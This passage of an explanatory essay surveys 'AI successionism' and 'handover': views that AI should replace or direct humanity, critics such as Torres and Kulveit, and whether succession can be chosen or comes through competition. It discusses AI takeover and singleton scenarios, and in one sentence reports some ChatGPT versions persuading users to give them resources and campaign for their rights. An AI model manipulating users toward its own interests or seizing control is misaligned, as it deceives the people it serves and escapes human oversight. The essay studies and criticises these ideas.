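For some years this was an argument among a few wealthy people and their friends. At a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The physicist Max Tegmark describes the scene in *Life 3.0*. According to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), Musk first became interested in AI as a way to fight Page's view. Critch later named that view "successionism".

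This disagreement reached a wider audience in 2025. In June the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, then said yes, and added that he wanted technology to transform people far more radically than it does today. Torres (2025) quotes the exchange in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. Later that year David A. Price wrote a Wall Street Journal essay about people he called "cheerful apocalyptics", including Sutton and Faggella. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told Price that only a small number of people believe humanity should get out of the way, but that they hold very influential positions, though nobody has published a reliable count of them.

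In a May 2026 Vox report on the movement, Sigal Samuel defined AI successionists as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it wrong to hold the machines back, or even to align them with human values. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label makes the problem look too small, because many people in Silicon Valley who reject AI successionism still want posthumans to take over from the human species, but want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves.

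The criticism is fair to some of these people but less fair to *Transhumanist Values*, which allows for people who prefer to stay as they are. It still exposes a gap in that text, because a right to remain human does little to protect people whose posthuman neighbours can outbid them for food and electricity. Displacement by enhanced people could hurt those who refused enhancement as badly as displacement by machines would.

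Musk's position seems to have changed. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers, including the AI researcher Gary Marcus, took Musk to be accepting the replacement of humanity. Musk didn't say in the post what would happen to people afterwards. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had taken the opposite position in May, writing that his company wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them" (Torres 2026, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*).

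By the end of 2026 much of the argument had shifted to "handover", in which people survive in comfort but let a benevolent AI direct their future. Three weeks after moving to San Francisco, Teslo found that many people there considered this one of the better outcomes, and asked at what point most of humanity would get to consent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then said that neither he nor his company supported handover. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that Amodei's earlier writing and more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic suggest that they do. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that most AI companies know people don't want a handover but have no better plan. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligence.

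### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, offers an explanation for why successionism spreads. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, but they also want to think of themselves as good. They find the prospect of becoming obsolete sad, and they don't want to be on the losing side of history. An idea that relieves all this discomfort will spread whether or not it is true. Successionism presents the builders as heroes, the outcome as inevitable and the future as good. It can also draw on respected ideas, such as opposition to racism, to make loyalty to one's own species look like another prejudice.

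One reader objected that it is bad form to explain why opponents hold a belief before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about the fear of AI. The objection is right that explaining why people believe in successionism doesn't show that it is false. Kulveit had said at the start that he was setting aside whether it is true, and he replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about how ideas of AI doom spread. His explanation is plausible for people who work at AI companies, but nobody has tested it, and it fits Hanson poorly because he defended strange descendants long before anyone could build one.

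Kulveit gives his own counter-arguments in an appendix. He argues that people could still become much wiser, individually or together, and should do so before they decide anything so final. Most people want their own children to inherit the world, so they could only be replaced through force or trickery. An AI's success in winning people over is also not evidence of moral insight. Some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for their rights, and later systems will be more persuasive.

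### Chosen succession and displacement by competition

Kulveit also accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some kind of succession may one day be desirable, then acting as though they had shown that the kinds likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. A wiser humanity might decide, after long reflection, to hand over to successors it had come to admire. He contrasts this with a "handover to moloch", in which competition determines the outcome.

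Some people who favour a handover make the same distinction. Tillman wants people to hand over to AIs that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, because the alternative may be to lock in the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century for ever. But Tillman also worries about amoral, profit-maximising AIs taking control of most of the world's resources. Faggella's position also implies that some successors would be unworthy. If ten kinds of AI compete and only one is worthy, that one has a one in ten chance of winning if worthiness has no effect on growth, and a lower chance if worthiness slows growth. Sutton's argument from inevitability doesn't distinguish between worthy and unworthy successors, since he predicts that the most intelligent agents will gain power whatever they are like.

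The wish to choose helps explain why handover appeals to people who fear displacement. A single benevolent AI with enough power could end the competition, much like the Gardener that Alexander hoped for in 2014. Teslo quotes a more recent essay in which Alexander says that if people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Such a handover would be a choice, though perhaps one made by a few people in one city, and it would reintroduce all the dangers of a singleton.

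Succession could also come about through millions of private choices. A man might one day find an AI kinder and more interesting than himself, and leave it everything he owns instead of having children. If most people did the same, humanity would dwindle without anyone being forced. Whether this counts as chosen succession depends mainly on whether his neighbours who want to raise a family can still afford a house and food. If competition from AI heirs has raised the price of land until nobody else can afford any, those neighbours have not chosen to go without children.
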